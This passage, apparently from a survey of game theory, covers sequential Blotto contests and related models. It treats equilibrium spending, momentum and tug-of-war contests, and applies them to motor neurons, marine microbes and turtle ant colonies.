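In the staged version of the Blotto game, each side starts with a fixed budget and the battles come one after another. Before each battle, both sides see who won the earlier ones and how much the rival has left, then choose at the same time how many units to send. Those units are gone whether the side wins or loses, and units left over at the end are worth nothing. In a best-of-$N$ contest, where $N$ is odd, the first side to win more than half of the $N$ battles wins the contest, and play stops there.

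A strategy must now specify what a side would do at every score and with every pair of remaining budgets. The usual solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium from every point play could reach. This excludes plans that a side would abandon when the time came.

### Working back from the last battle

Backward induction solves such a game by starting with the last battle. For example, in a best-of-five contest under the lottery rule, a fifth battle takes place only if the score is 2–2, and each side then sends everything it has left.

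Now go back one battle. Suppose the stronger side leads 2–1, with 40 units left against 24. It needs one more win, while the weaker side needs two. If the weaker side sends 12 units to each battle, the stronger side's options include:

| Sent to the fourth battle | Kept for the fifth | Chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 76.9% |
| 30 | 10 | 84.4% |
| 20 | 20 | 85.9% |
| 10 | 30 | 84.4% |

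It is a mistake for the stronger side to send everything to the fourth battle to finish the contest at once, because that leaves nothing for a decider. It is also a mistake for the weaker side to send everything to the fourth battle to stay in the contest, because it must win the fifth as well. If the stronger side sends 20 units to each battle, the weaker side wins both 14.1% of the time with an even split, 12.7% if it sends 16 and then 8, and never if it sends all 24 at once. The two even splits are therefore best replies to each other.

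These results give each side's chance of winning from a score of 2–1. A similar calculation gives the chances from 1–2, and we can use both to solve the third battle, then the second and the first.

### The even-split theorem

Klumpp and Konrad (2018), in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, proved that the pattern holds for any odd number of battles. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, each side sends the same number of units to every battle that takes place. If one side needs $i$ more wins and the other needs $j$, at most $i+j-1$ battles remain, and a side with $a$ units left sends

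$$\frac{a}{i+j-1}.$$

Adam Solomon had independently found the even-split equilibrium for a narrower class of win rules, but had not proved that it was the only one. Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon published the result together in *The dynamics of majoritarian Blotto games* (2019).

The theorem needs a win rule in which luck matters enough. A side's chance of winning a battle must rise with its commitment, and each extra unit must add less than the one before. There is also a stricter condition. If $p$ is the side's chance of winning and $p_x$ is the amount that one more unit adds to it, the ratio

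$$\frac{p_x}{1-p}$$

must fall as the side sends more. The ratio measures how likely an extra unit is to rescue a battle that the side would otherwise have lost. Under the lottery rule it equals $1/(x+y)$, which does fall. Tullock's rule qualifies for every exponent up to 1, but the highest-bid rule doesn't qualify.

The proof compares two successive battles. Suppose a side facing 12 units each time plans to send 30 units to one battle and 10 to the next. It wins both 32.5% of the time and loses both 15.6% of the time. If it sends 20 to each instead, it wins both 39.1% of the time and loses both 14.1% of the time. Winning both is the best result and losing both is the worst, so the even plan is better at any score where both results are possible. Klumpp and Konrad deal separately with scores at which one win or one loss would end the contest.

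The stricter condition guarantees that a more even split makes losing both battles less likely. Suppose instead that each unit added a flat 1/40 to the chance of winning a battle. A side with 40 units that needed one win from two battles would be certain to get it by putting all 40 into one battle, but would lose both a quarter of the time if it put 20 into each.

### Why an early win creates no momentum

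In the running example, the two sides send 20 and 12 units to every battle, and the stronger side wins each one with probability 0.625. It wins the best-of-five contest about 72.5% of the time, the same as if all five battles took place at once with these commitments. Its chance changes with the score as follows:

| Score (stronger–weaker) | Stronger side's chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|
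| 0–0 | 72.5% |
| 1–0 | 84.8% |
| 0–1 | 51.9% |
| 2–0 | 94.7% |
| 1–1 | 68.4% |
| 0–2 | 24.4% |
| 2–1 | 85.9% |
| 1–2 | 39.1% |
| 2–2 | 62.5% |

An early win brings a side closer to victory, but it doesn't create momentum (a better chance of winning the next battle). The stronger side has a 62.5% chance of winning the next battle at every score in the table.

A side has reason to save for later battles because they can be more decisive, but it also has reason to spend early because later battles may never take place. Klumpp and Konrad show that these two effects cancel exactly. In the running example, winning the first battle instead of losing it raises the stronger side's chance of winning the contest from 51.9% to 84.8%, a gain of 33 percentage points. The fifth battle settles the whole contest, but the sides reach it only 33% of the time, so at the start it matters as much as the first.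 All five battles matter equally, because any one of them affects the final result only if the other four would split two each, and that is equally likely for each battle.

If the weaker side doubles its first commitment from 12 units to 24, its chance of winning that battle rises from 37.5% to 54.5%. But it then has only 9 units for each remaining battle, and its chance of winning the whole contest drops from 27.5% to 24.2%.

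All this assumes that the winner of a battle uses no resources beyond the units it sent. In *Blotto Games with Costly Winnings*, players also need resources for maintenance.

### Longer and shorter contests

Since the chance of winning each battle stays the same, luck averages out more over a longer series, so the stronger side should prefer a long series and the weaker side a short one. With 100 units against 60, the stronger side wins a single battle 62.5% of the time, a best-of-three contest 68.4% of the time and a best-of-seven about 76%. It wins a best-of-21 contest 88% of the time, even though it has fewer than five units for each of the 21 possible battles.

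This depends on the lottery rule, under which only the ratio of the two commitments matters. Klumpp and Konrad also consider a rule that gives each side one free unit in every battle. With 20 units against 5, the stronger side wins a single battle 78% of the time. Its chance of winning the contest peaks at 86.7% with 11 battles, then falls towards one half as the number of battles grows. In a series of 1,000 battles, the stronger side adds only 0.02 units to its free one in each battle, so its larger budget hardly affects the result.

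### When the sides can top up their budgets

Momentum appears once the sides can buy more units between battles and keep the money they don't spend. Tilman Klumpp and Mattias Polborn analysed this case in 2006 with the lottery rule. Suppose two equal rivals play a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, and each unit costs 1. Working backwards:

1. In a deciding third battle, each rival spends 25 and expects a profit of 25.
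2. In the second battle, the leader gets 100 by winning but only a decider worth 25 by losing, so it has 75 at stake. The trailing side can gain only the decider, so it has 25 at stake. The leader spends about 14 and the other side about 5, and the leader wins three times in four.
3. In the first battle, each rival compares a lead worth about 67 with a deficit worth less than 2. Each spends about 16.

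The winner of the first battle wins the contest 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% if both sides had equal fixed budgets. The trailing side is discouraged because catching up would only lead to an even contest, on which it would have to spend more.

The two rivals also spend more on early battles. Together they spend about 33 on the first, 19 on the second and an average of 12.5 on the third. They spend 50 on a deciding third battle, but need one only a quarter of the time.

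The effect is more extreme in Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock's 2009 version, where the highest bid wins each battle. In a deciding battle, evenly matched rivals bid so much that neither expects a profit. A side that has lost the first of three battles therefore gains nothing by levelling the score, so it gives up. Both rivals concentrate their spending on the first battle. A separate prize for each win gives the trailing side a reason to continue.

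Real contests often lie between fixed and open budgets. Klumpp and Konrad suggest that budget limits constrain contestants more in short campaigns, and cite a comparison between Alexander the Great's campaign in Asia, which lasted over ten years, and Napoleon's invasion of Russia, which lasted less than six months. Similarly, a tennis player can recover between matches but has little time to recover between sets.

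### Counting every win

Suppose each battle carries its own prize and a side wants the largest total. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2023), in *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games*, prove that, under the lottery rule, spending in proportion to the prizes is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any number of players. Before battle $t$ of $m$, a player with $B$ units left sends

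$$B\,\frac{v_t}{v_t+\dots+v_m},$$

where $v_t$ is the prize in that battle.

This is the same plan as in Friedman's advertising game, where all the battles take place at once. Seeing the earlier results makes no difference, because points already won don't change what the remaining prizes are worth.

Seeing the rival's remaining budget doesn't help either, as long as the rival follows the rule. Suppose 100 units again face 60 for prizes of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 points, and the stronger side sends 50 units to the first battle instead of 30. It expects 3.3 more points from that battle, but it then has 50 units against 42 for the remaining 70 points and expects 5.7 fewer points from those battles. Its expected total falls from 62.5 to 60.1.

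This equilibrium is the only one for two players under the lottery rule, but it is not known whether that is true for more players. Anbarci and colleagues overreach when they extend the existence result to Tullock's rule with any positive exponent. They prove only that the last unit sent to each battle earns the same, which can also be true of a bad plan. With an exponent of 2, the weaker side in the running example can gain by abandoning the even split, as it can when all the battles take place at once.

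The proportional rule also depends on each side aiming for the largest total. Suppose three battles are worth 49, 49 and 2 points, and a side needs more than half the points to win the contest. Any two wins are enough, so this is a best-of-three contest. The even-split theorem applies, and each side sends a third of its budget to the 2-point battle.

### Recovering strength between battles

Sela and Erez (2013), in *Dynamic contests with resource constraints*, appear to contradict these results. They also study players who count every win, but find that commitments stay level or decline over the series when the prizes are equal. Klumpp and Konrad present this as a contrast between counting wins and needing a majority, but the objective can't be the reason, because under the proportional theorem players who count every win also spend evenly when the prizes are equal.

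The difference comes from what happens to the units after a battle. In Sela and Erez's model, a player loses only a fraction $\alpha$ of the units it sends and recovers the rest. If $\alpha=0.8$, the stronger side in the running example sends 25, 25, 25, 25 and 20 units, and the weaker side sends 15, 15, 15, 15 and 12. The stronger side loses only 20 units in each of the first four battles, because it recovers the other five. It sends its remaining 20 to the last battle, after which recovered units have no use. Each battle therefore uses up a fifth of the initial budget. When $\alpha=1$, each side also splits the units it sends equally across the battles.

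The same pattern appears when a majority decides. Sela (2021), in *Resource Allocations in Multi-Stage Contests*, solved the best-of-three contest with a separate loss rate for each of the first two battles. If the rates are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and neither is too small, a side with budget $B$ sends

$$\frac{B}{3\alpha},\qquad \frac{B}{3\beta},\qquad \frac{B}{3}$$

to the three battles. The third commitment is never the largest, but the second exceeds the first if players recover better after the second battle. Sela remarks that players who recover almost nothing have practically no resources left for the third battle. The paper's own formulas contradict this, since they leave a third of the budget.

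A player who recovers enough of what it spends has no reason to save. In a contest of two battles, a player who recovers at least half puts its whole budget into the first. *Sequential contests with synergy and budget constraints* (2014) finds that players in another two-stage contest split their budgets equally between the stages when the budgets are tight, whatever value they place on the prizes.

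### Tug-of-war

Some contests have no maximum length. In a tug-of-war, a side wins by getting a certain number of victories ahead of its rival, just as a tennis player at deuce must get two points ahead. Since the lead can go back and forth indefinitely, neither side can divide its budget by the largest number of battles that might remain.

Klumpp (2021), in *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, found an equilibrium in which both sides always send the same share of what they have left. The ratio of their budgets therefore never changes, and neither does the chance of winning each battle. With equal budgets, if a side needs a lead of $L$ and one side is currently $d$ ahead, the share is

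$$\frac{1}{(L+d)(L-d)}.$$

When winning requires a lead of two, a player spends a quarter of the remaining budget at deuce and a third when one side is ahead. A player with 100 units sends 25 to the first battle and 25 of the remaining 75 to the second. If the score returns to deuce, the player sends 12.5 units to each of the next two battles. This amount halves with each further return to deuce, so the budget never runs out.

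When the budgets differ, the share also depends on which side is ahead. The table shows the shares for a required lead of three, using Tullock's rule with an exponent of 1/2:

| Position | 100 units against 60 | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker side two ahead | 24.5% | 20% |
| Weaker side one ahead | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Level | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| Stronger side one ahead | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Stronger side two ahead | 17.5% | 20% |

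With 100 units against 60, the stronger side, meaning the one with the larger budget, wins each battle 56% of the time and the contest 68% of the time. Both sides spend most heavily when the weaker side is about to win the contest. A long contest favours the larger budget, so the weaker side has good reason to try to finish it, and the stronger side has good reason to prevent that.

Under the exact rule, each side divides its remaining budget by the number of battles that would be left on average if the lead were reversed, and sends that amount to the next battle. If the stronger side were two ahead, the contest would last another 4.1 battles on average, so when it is two behind, both sides send about 1/4.1 of what they have. In one of Klumpp's examples, a side needs a lead of six to win, and one budget is five times the other. When the poorer side is one victory from winning, both sides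 send more than 38% of their remaining units.

In simulations with a required lead of six, the sides finished with more than a third of their budgets unspent on average. They had reason to hold some back, since a side that planned to use everything might have nothing left if the contest went on.

Klumpp derived the formula exactly but had to use a computer to check whether either side could improve on it. The check succeeded for exponents up to 1/2 and failed for larger ones, including the lottery rule's. Under the lottery rule, a weaker side that is one victory from winning can sometimes do better by sending everything it has, or by sending nothing and waiting.

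When effort costs money and there is no fixed budget, the win rule again strongly affects when players make an effort. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* shows that under Tullock's rule, both players keep making an effort until the last battle. In an earlier model by Konrad and Kovenock, where the highest bid wins, players compete in only one or two positions.

### Choosing budgets in advance

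Athletes choose how hard to train before a match, but can't add to their stamina during it. Candidates and armies also build up resources before a contest. Klumpp and Konrad model this by adding an earlier stage, in which both sides choose their budgets at the same time and pay for every unit. The two sides then see each other's budgets and play the best-of-$N$ contest.

Suppose each unit costs 1, the prize is $V$, and the lottery rule decides each battle. If $n=(N+1)/2$ wins are enough, each side buys

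$$\frac{n}{4^n}\binom{N}{n}V$$

units, as long as this leaves it with a profit. For a prize of 100:

| Length of contest | Each side's budget | Total spent | Each side's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battle | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Best of three | 37.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
| Best of five | 46.9 | 93.8 | 3.1 |

Both sides still have an even chance of winning, so the extra money helps neither. They spend more because a small budget advantage has a greater effect on the result of a longer series.

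In a best-of-seven contest, the formula would have each side spend 54.7 for an even chance of winning 100, which is a loss on average. So no equilibrium with equal fixed budgets exists, and the sides have to randomise. As the series gets longer, choosing a budget becomes more like bidding in an all-pay auction. Klumpp and Konrad prove that if each side draws its budget uniformly between 0 and 100, the most either can gain by changing its strategy shrinks towards zero as the number of battles grows. Rent dissipation is then almost complete, even though luck affects every battle.

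Buying the whole budget in advance also costs more than paying as the contest unfolds. In a best-of-three contest, the two rivals spend an average of about 75 in total if they must buy everything in advance, compared with 64 if they can top up their forces as they go. They use nearly the same amount of force in both cases, but half the time one side wins the first two battles, and rivals who bought in advance have both paid for a third that never takes place.

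The result depends on the win rule. If each side has one free unit in every battle, budgets hardly affect a very long series, and the rivals spend almost nothing.

### Momentum in sport and primaries

Counting wins can give a false impression of momentum. In the running example, the side that wins the first battle also wins the second 53% of the time, even though the first result has no effect on the second, because the first winner is more likely to be the stronger side. If the stronger side won each battle 80% of the time, the figure would be 68%. Researchers therefore have to measure the sides' strengths before treating a run of wins as evidence of momentum.

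Klumpp and Konrad report that studies of sport have produced mixed results, both on whether momentum exists and on whether players put more effort into early rounds. Sela describes a 1999 study of American professional leagues by Christopher Ferrall and Anthony Smith, which found that teams tried as hard as they could in every game instead of saving effort for later ones. This is consistent with there being no momentum, but it may only mean that players recover between games and have little to ration.

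There is better evidence that fixed budgets affect effort in knockout tournaments. Rick Harbaugh and Klumpp predicted in 2005 that weaker contestants would use more of their strength in the first round and that stronger ones would save more for the second. They found support for this in a rule change in the American men's college basketball tournament. Their finding doesn't conflict with the even-split theorem, because a team that loses in the first round has no second battle in which to use what it saved.

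Primaries are harder to interpret because an early win can change several things at once. Klumpp and Konrad list research on three of them: new donations to the winner, publicity that makes later spending more effective, and voters who learn from earlier results. Any of these could help an early winner even if rivals were never discouraged. Koleman Strumpf (2002) also identified an opposing force that favours candidates who win later.

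The candidates' aims are uncertain too. Anbarci and colleagues point out that Hillary Clinton kept competing with Bernie Sanders in the 2016 Democratic primaries after winning more than enough delegates for the nomination. In a best-of-$N$ contest, spending would stop at that point. They suggest that candidates want to enter the general election with an impressive record, which makes extra delegates valuable.

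The even-split theorem fits best when candidates accept a lump sum of public funding and can't also raise private money. A candidate who can turn a win in one state into donations before the next state votes has a budget that depends on the results, so momentum in that campaign wouldn't contradict the theorem.

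## Biological competition, where each win must be maintained

In most of the staged contests described so far, a side uses up only the units it sends to each battle. Some organisms and cells also have to use resources to keep what they have won, so an early win can make later ones harder. One example is how nerve cells divide up a muscle.

### The motor neuron puzzle

A skeletal muscle contains thousands of fibres, which nerve cells called motor neurons cause to contract. At birth, several motor neurons connect to each fibre. Over about the next two weeks, each fibre loses all but one of these connections, although each neuron usually stays connected to many fibres. In Blotto terms, the fibres are battlefields, and a neuron's score is the number of fibres it ends up with.

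Some neurons respond to weaker signals than others, so they are active more often. This gives them an advantage on any single fibre, because activity strengthens a connection, but the less active neurons end up with more fibres. This pattern is absent at birth, which suggests that the competition produces it.

This outcome is useful to the animal because a weak signal activates only small groups of fibres and a stronger one adds larger groups, an arrangement called the size principle. It is puzzling that neurons with a disadvantage on each fibre can finish with more fibres overall. Nowik, Zamir and Segev (2012), in *Losing the battle but winning the war*, proposed an explanation based on the order in which the contests end.

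### Why winning late can be better

The model relies on two experimental findings. The more active a fibre is, the sooner its contest ends. A neuron that wins a fibre also has to maintain the connection, which leaves it fewer resources for the fibres still in dispute.

Nowik and colleagues simulated 100 neurons and 10,000 fibres. They gave each neuron a random activity level between 0 and 1 and connected it to each fibre with probability 0.05, so a fibre started with five connections on average. They then compared the more active half of the neurons with the less active half.

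A fibre's activity is the sum of the activity levels of its neurons, which average 0.75 in the more active group and 0.25 in the less active one. A fibre with four connections from the more active group and one from the other therefore typically has an activity of 3.25, while a fibre with the opposite mix has 1.75. Both mixes are equally common, but contests end sooner on fibres with the first mix. The more active group therefore tends to win early and has to maintain those wins while many other contests are still undecided.

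In the simulation, the contests end one at a time. If $P_k$ is the more active group's basic chance of winning fibre $k$, and $W_{k-1}$ is its lead in fibres won so far, its actual chance is

$$P_k-0.005\,W_{k-1}.$$

A lead of 20 fibres thus lowers its chance on the next one by ten percentage points.

In one version, the basic chance equals the group's share $q$ of the connections to the fibre. A second version favours the more active neurons by using

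$$\frac{1-e^{-3q}}{1-e^{-3}},$$

which gives them an 82% chance when they have half the connections. In both versions, the more active group leads early on but has won fewer fibres by the end, on average over 100 runs. The less active neurons can therefore "lose the battle but win the war", provided that their disadvantage on each fibre isn't too extreme.

Under the formula, if the two groups have equal basic chances, each further contest reduces the expected lead by 1%, so about 95% of it disappears within 300 contests. The final score depends mainly on the last few hundred fibres, where the less active neurons have most of the connections.

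The same formula keeps the final gap small. Once the less active group is 100 fibres ahead, it has at most a 50% chance of winning the next fibre, even if all the connections there are its own. It can therefore finish no more than about 100 fibres ahead on average, or 1% of the total. The simulation explains the direction of the size principle, but it can't produce a large difference between the two groups. *The game motoneurons play* (Nowik, 2009) analyses a wider range of rules mathematically and includes an equation for predicting how strong the effect should be in different muscles.

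This is a game only in a limited sense, because a neuron's "strategy" is its activity level, which it can't choose. The model calculates how that fixed level affects the number of fibres the neuron wins.

### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

If less active neurons do better, silencing some neurons might help them, but experiments gave conflicting results. In 1983, Richard Ribchester and Torfinn Taxt blocked the activity of some neurons in rats for a long period, without letting it resume, and those neurons ended up with fewer fibres than usual. In 1987, Edward Callaway and colleagues blocked some neurons in newborn rabbits for about four days and then let them recover. These neurons ended up with more fibres than usual.

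Nowik and colleagues reproduced both results in a simulation by changing only the length of the block, which began halfway through the series of contests. A group that stayed blocked until the end won fewer fibres than an unblocked control group. A group that recovered 70% of the way through the series won more than the control group, despite losing heavily during the block.

This happens because silencing a neuron also makes its fibres less active, which delays the contests for them. If the neuron recovers in time, it can compete for those fibres late, when winning takes fewer resources. Callaway's group observed this kind of delay in a 1989 study.

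One mechanism accounts for both results, which counts in the model's favour. A 1999 model by Michael Barber and Jeff Lichtman also produced the size principle and the effect of the short block, but it did so by assuming that activity harms a neuron's connections much more than it helps them, and it didn't cover the long block.

However, the two experiments differed in more than the length of the block. They used different species and muscles, and Ribchester and Taxt studied connections that nerves had re-formed with muscles, instead of the original connections in a newborn animal. An experiment that varied only the length of the block would be a better test.

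### Removing a competitor with a laser

All these models assume that neurons compete for a fibre. Robinson (2012), in *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions*, lists two other possible explanations for the lost connections. They might disappear at random, or the neuron and muscle might determine in advance which connection survives.

Turney and Lichtman (2012), in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, tested this in seven- or eight-day-old mice. They found sites where two axons, the long extensions of nerve cells, met the same muscle fibre, and destroyed one axon with a laser. In 14 of the 15 successful cases, they removed the axon that seemed stronger. The other axon occupied only 12% of the site on average and would normally have had about a one in three chance of surviving.

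All 14 weaker axons survived and grew. By the next day, most had taken over the entire site, including some that had started with 5% of it or less. If each had kept its usual chance of survival, the probability that all 14 would remain would have been less than one in three million. At 18 other sites, one axon had recently withdrawn, leaving only its rival. Turney and Lichtman destroyed the remaining axon at these sites too, and in ten cases the withdrawn axon grew back and took over.

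This is strong evidence that the presence of one axon causes the loss of another. It doesn't test the rest of the neuron model, because the experiment didn't vary the neurons' activity, measure the resources used to maintain a connection, or count how many fibres each neuron eventually controlled. Turney and Lichtman's own simple model also ends with one axon per fibre, even though maintaining a connection takes no resources in it. In that model, axons withdraw from small patches at random, and the axon with the most contacts nearby usually fills the gap.

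The most direct evidence that maintaining connections uses up resources comes from a 2003 study by Narayanan Kasthuri and Lichtman. Late in the competition, neurons with fewer connections had a clear advantage over neurons with more. Limited resources would produce this pattern, but other cells may also influence the outcome. *Tumor necrosis factor alpha mediates neuromuscular synapse elimination* reports that injecting young muscles with a signalling protein made nerve endings retract, and proposes that muscle sends this signal to the nerve.

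### When the winner pays a fee

Irit Nowik and Tahl Nowik developed the idea of costly wins into a general game in *Blotto Games with Costly Winnings*. Unlike the neurons, the players choose how much to invest in each stage. The lottery rule determines the winner, who then pays a fixed fee representing all the future costs of keeping the prize. Each player must keep enough in reserve to pay the fee if it wins.

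Let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the two players' remaining resources before stage $k$. The stage is worth $w_k$, all the remaining stages including this one are worth $W_k$, and the fee is $c_k$. The first player should invest

$$a_k=\frac{w_k}{W_k}A_k-\frac{A_k}{A_k+B_k}c_k.$$

The first term is the proportional plan from staged games without fees. The second is the player's expected fee, since the player wins the stage with probability $A_k/(A_k+B_k)$. The other player uses the same rule with its own resources.

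Suppose there are two stages of equal value, each player has 10 units, and the winner of the first stage pays a fee of 2. The proportional plan invests 5 units in the first stage. Each player has an even chance of paying the fee, so each subtracts the expected fee of 1 and invests 4. The winner then has $10-4-2=4$ units left and the loser has 6. Both invest everything in the second stage, so the first-stage winner has a 40% chance of winning again.

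Each player wins one stage on average:

$$\tfrac12(1+0.4)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.$$

A player who ignored the fee and invested 5 units would win the first stage more often, but its average would fall to about 0.988. Investing only 3 units would lower it to about 0.987.

The theorem requires both players to have enough resources. If there are $n$ stages worth $W$ in total, each player must start with more than

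$$M=W\max_{1\le k\le n}\left(\frac{c_k}{w_k}+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{c_i}{W_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $c_n=0$ because nothing follows the last stage. This ensures that a player who follows the rule can always afford the next fee, even after winning every stage so far. In the two-stage example $M$ is 4, so 10 units are plenty. When both players have more than $M$, the equilibrium is unique, and each player can guarantee its equilibrium payoff whatever the other does. The theorem doesn't cover poorer players, who may have to plan around the danger of running out.

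The resources used to maintain wins don't change the average result. With initial resources $A$ and $B$, the first player still wins $A/(A+B)$ of the total value on average. If the five battles in the running example come one after another under the lottery rule, and the winner of each of the first four uses 5 units to maintain that win, the stronger side still wins 3.125 battlefields on average.

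The fees do make the odds in the second battle depend on who wins the first. The stronger side has a 62.5% chance of winning the first battle. Its chance of winning the second is 61.0% if it wins the first and 64.9% if it loses.

Fees also affect the timing of investment. The table shows how much the two sides invest between them in each battle:

| Fees after the first four battles | Combined investment in battles 1 to 5 |
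|---|---|
| None | 32, 32, 32, 32, 32 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 27, 27, 27, 27, 32 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 28, 29, 30, 31, 32 |

The last row is closest to the neurons' situation, because each win takes 1 unit for every battle still to come. An early win therefore takes more to maintain than a late one, and investment rises steadily. For business competition, Nowik and colleagues likewise advise putting more into later contests if wins are costly to maintain.

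### Microbes with a limited average strength

Estimates put the number of marine plankton species at more than 200,000, although classical theory predicts that two species that compete for the same resources in the same way can't coexist for long. In *Biodiversity of marine microbes is safeguarded by phenotypic heterogeneity in ecological traits*, Menden-Deuer, Rowlett and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation for this coexistence based on variation within each species.

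In one model of biological competition, every individual has a strength between 0 and 1, and the average strength of a species can't exceed 1/2. Individuals meet in pairs. The stronger reproduces and the weaker dies, and if they are equal, nothing happens. A species' strategy is how it distributes strength among its members.

A species whose members all have strength 1/2 is easy to beat. A rival with the same average strength wins 99 encounters out of 100 if one of its 100 members has strength 0 and the other 99 have strength of about 0.505. The paper calls this strategy "Lake Wobegon", after the fictional town where all the children are above average.

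The solution is to spread strength evenly from 0 to 1. A rival then gains nothing by redistributing its strength, as with uniform commitments in the equal-budget Blotto game. Against this even spread, an individual of strength $x$ scores $2x-1$ on average, so a rival species with an average strength of 1/2 scores zero. A rival with an average of 0.4 scores −0.2 per encounter and declines. Menden-Deuer and colleagues prove that when strength can take any value from 0 to 1, even distributions are the only equilibrium strategies for any number of species.

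This is the General Lotto game with equal budgets. Average strength replaces the average budget, the stronger individual always wins, and the best distribution is uniform from zero to twice the average. General Lotto normally sets no upper limit on a commitment, but the microbes' limit of 1 makes no difference here because an equilibrium strategy never exceeds it. Since individuals meet one rival at a time, the two-player solution also works with many species. In the three-player Blotto game described earlier, by contrast, a player had to beat both rivals at once.

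The microbe model also matches Hart's General Lotto game for whole soldiers if strength can take only $M+1$ evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. When $M$ is odd, every value must be equally common. When $M$ is even, the frequencies can alternate between two numbers, as in $a,b,a,b,a$.

The six-soldier game has this second pattern. Shuffling 0, 2 and 4 uses the numbers from 0 to 4 in the ratio 1:0:1:0:1, and the other optimal strategy described earlier uses them in the ratio 1:3:1:3:1.

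Menden-Deuer and colleagues also simulated 301 species that all used equilibrium strategies, and only a few died out over 50 to 100 rounds. But this result depends on the assumption that each new individual's strength is drawn from the distribution for its whole species rather than inherited from its parent. If strong parents had strong offspring, the weak members would gradually disappear and the distribution would change.

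Species that coexist in this model can also die out by chance. Evenly spread species have no advantage over one another, so nothing helps a species recover from chance losses. In the simulations, populations of only tens of individuals sometimes died out this way. Larger populations take longer to disappear, so 100 rounds aren't enough to show that hundreds of species could coexist indefinitely.

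*Diversity strengthens competing teams* applies the same game to teams and finds that the equilibrium strategies again use the most varied mix of abilities. The title slightly overstates the result, since such a team only breaks even against any other team with the same average ability. Variety protects the team from a rival that could exploit a more predictable one.

### Why evolution may not reach the equilibrium

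An equilibrium is a better prediction of what we should find in nature if evolution tends to move species towards it. Karlsson, Gerlee and Rowlett (2025), in *An adaptive dynamics framework for microbial ecology and evolution*, tested whether evolution does this in the microbe game. They assumed mutations are rare and make only small changes to a species' distribution of strength, and that a mutation spreads if it does well against the existing population.

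They proved that the distributions that stay unchanged under this process are exactly the equilibria of the game. But the equilibria are unstable, in the sense that evolution doesn't bring a species back after a small change moves it away. When strength can take any value and the average is already 1/2, the distribution keeps changing, but its overall distance from the even distribution stays the same, so the disturbance neither fades nor grows without limit.

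Suppose a species is spread evenly across the range of strengths, except for a small surplus of individuals at strength 1/2. Slightly stronger individuals can beat the surplus, so mutations that produce more of them spread. The species then has fewer members at the top of the range, which keeps its average strength within the limit. These changes create opportunities for other mutations, and the process continues. In a numerical example with 51 levels of strength, changing the number of individuals at the middle level by 1% started this process.

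Karlsson and colleagues also show that the game has no evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that resists every rare alternative. An even distribution ties with any rival of the same average strength, so it can't drive that rival out.

*The Emergence of League and Sub-League Structure in the Population Lotto Game (2022)* makes a similar point about players who repeatedly switch to the best reply. Strategies in these games can beat one another in a cycle, and this switching tends to lead players away from equilibrium.

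The 2025 result weakens the earlier prediction that microbes should typically have evenly distributed traits. Some species that start with an average strength below 1/2 can evolve to the even distribution, but only from particular starting points. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that continual change could itself help explain why microbes are so diverse. However, their equations can eventually give a negative number of individuals at some strengths, which has no biological meaning, so they describe some species only for a limited time.

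### Turtle ants and attackers that don't respond

Turtle ants also divide a limited force over several sites, but the main model of their behaviour isn't a game. A colony of *Cephalotes rohweri* nests in several holes in wood, and its soldiers block the entrances with their armoured heads. Donaldson-Matasci, Powell and Dornhaus (2022) worked out in *Distributing defenses* how a colony should divide its soldiers among nests that differ in value, entrance size and risk of attack.

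They assumed that attacks arrive at random, at a fixed average rate for each nest. If a nest faces $a$ attacks per season on average, and its soldiers repel each one with probability $d$, its chance of surviving the season is

$$e^{-a(1-d)}.$$

The colony then chooses the allocation that saves the most total value on average. Because a nest needs enough soldiers to block its entrance, a small colony should defend a few nests well and leave the rest undefended. In one example, a colony has four low-risk nests, two of them five times as valuable as the others. It should defend all four only if it has at least 7 soldiers when the entrances are small, or at least 30 when they are large.

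In one version of the model, a nest with a large entrance remains vulnerable however many soldiers block it. With the numbers the researchers used, even unlimited soldiers would repel only 72% of attacks. The nest would then have a 76% chance of surviving a season with an average of one attack, but only a 6% chance with an average of ten. When risk rises, the colony should therefore move soldiers to nests that are easier to defend.

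Colonies did this in laboratory experiments in 2017. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers designed this version with the species and those experiments in mind, so it isn't an independent test. The same experiments contradict one of the model's predictions. Colonies should defend nests with small entrances first when soldiers are scarce, but they didn't prefer those nests.

This is an optimisation problem because the attack rates are fixed. An empty nest is attacked no more often than a well-defended one, so the colony has no reason to be unpredictable. Suppose a colony has four soldiers and four equally valuable nests with small entrances, each facing one attack per season on average. Two soldiers repel almost every attack, one repels half, and an empty nest almost always falls when attacked. Putting two soldiers in each of two nests saves 2.73 nests on average, compared with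 2.43 if each nest gets one soldier.

If the attackers can see where the soldiers are, they can direct the same total number of attacks wherever they will do the most damage. Leaving two nests empty, which was the better plan against random attacks, is then the worse one, because all the attacks go to the empty nests and the colony saves only 2.27 nests on average. With one soldier in each nest, the attackers can do no better than spread their attacks evenly, so the colony still saves 2.43.

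## Moving first, revealing plans and learning from repeated play

A Blotto player who reveals a plan gives the rival a chance to exploit it. In the running example, under the highest-bid rule, the stronger side wins an average of 3.5 battlefields if its plan stays hidden and three if the rival sees it first. The second lobby in a vote-buying contest has an advantage because it can respond to the first lobby's offers, just as attackers of a turtle ant colony would if they could see which nests were empty.

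A rival that sees the stronger side's plan can still use its equilibrium strategy, which holds the stronger side to 3.5 battlefields, and it can often find a better reply. Moving first can therefore help only if it takes away some of the rival's replies, or if the game isn't a constant-sum contest between two players.

### A commitment the rival must match or abandon

In *When showing your hand pays off*, Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020) studied a General Lotto game in which one side publicly moves first. It places some units on a battlefield and can't change the number later. The rival either matches them and wins the battlefield, or abandons the battlefield and saves its units. Both sides then play a General Lotto game for the other battlefields with their remaining units.

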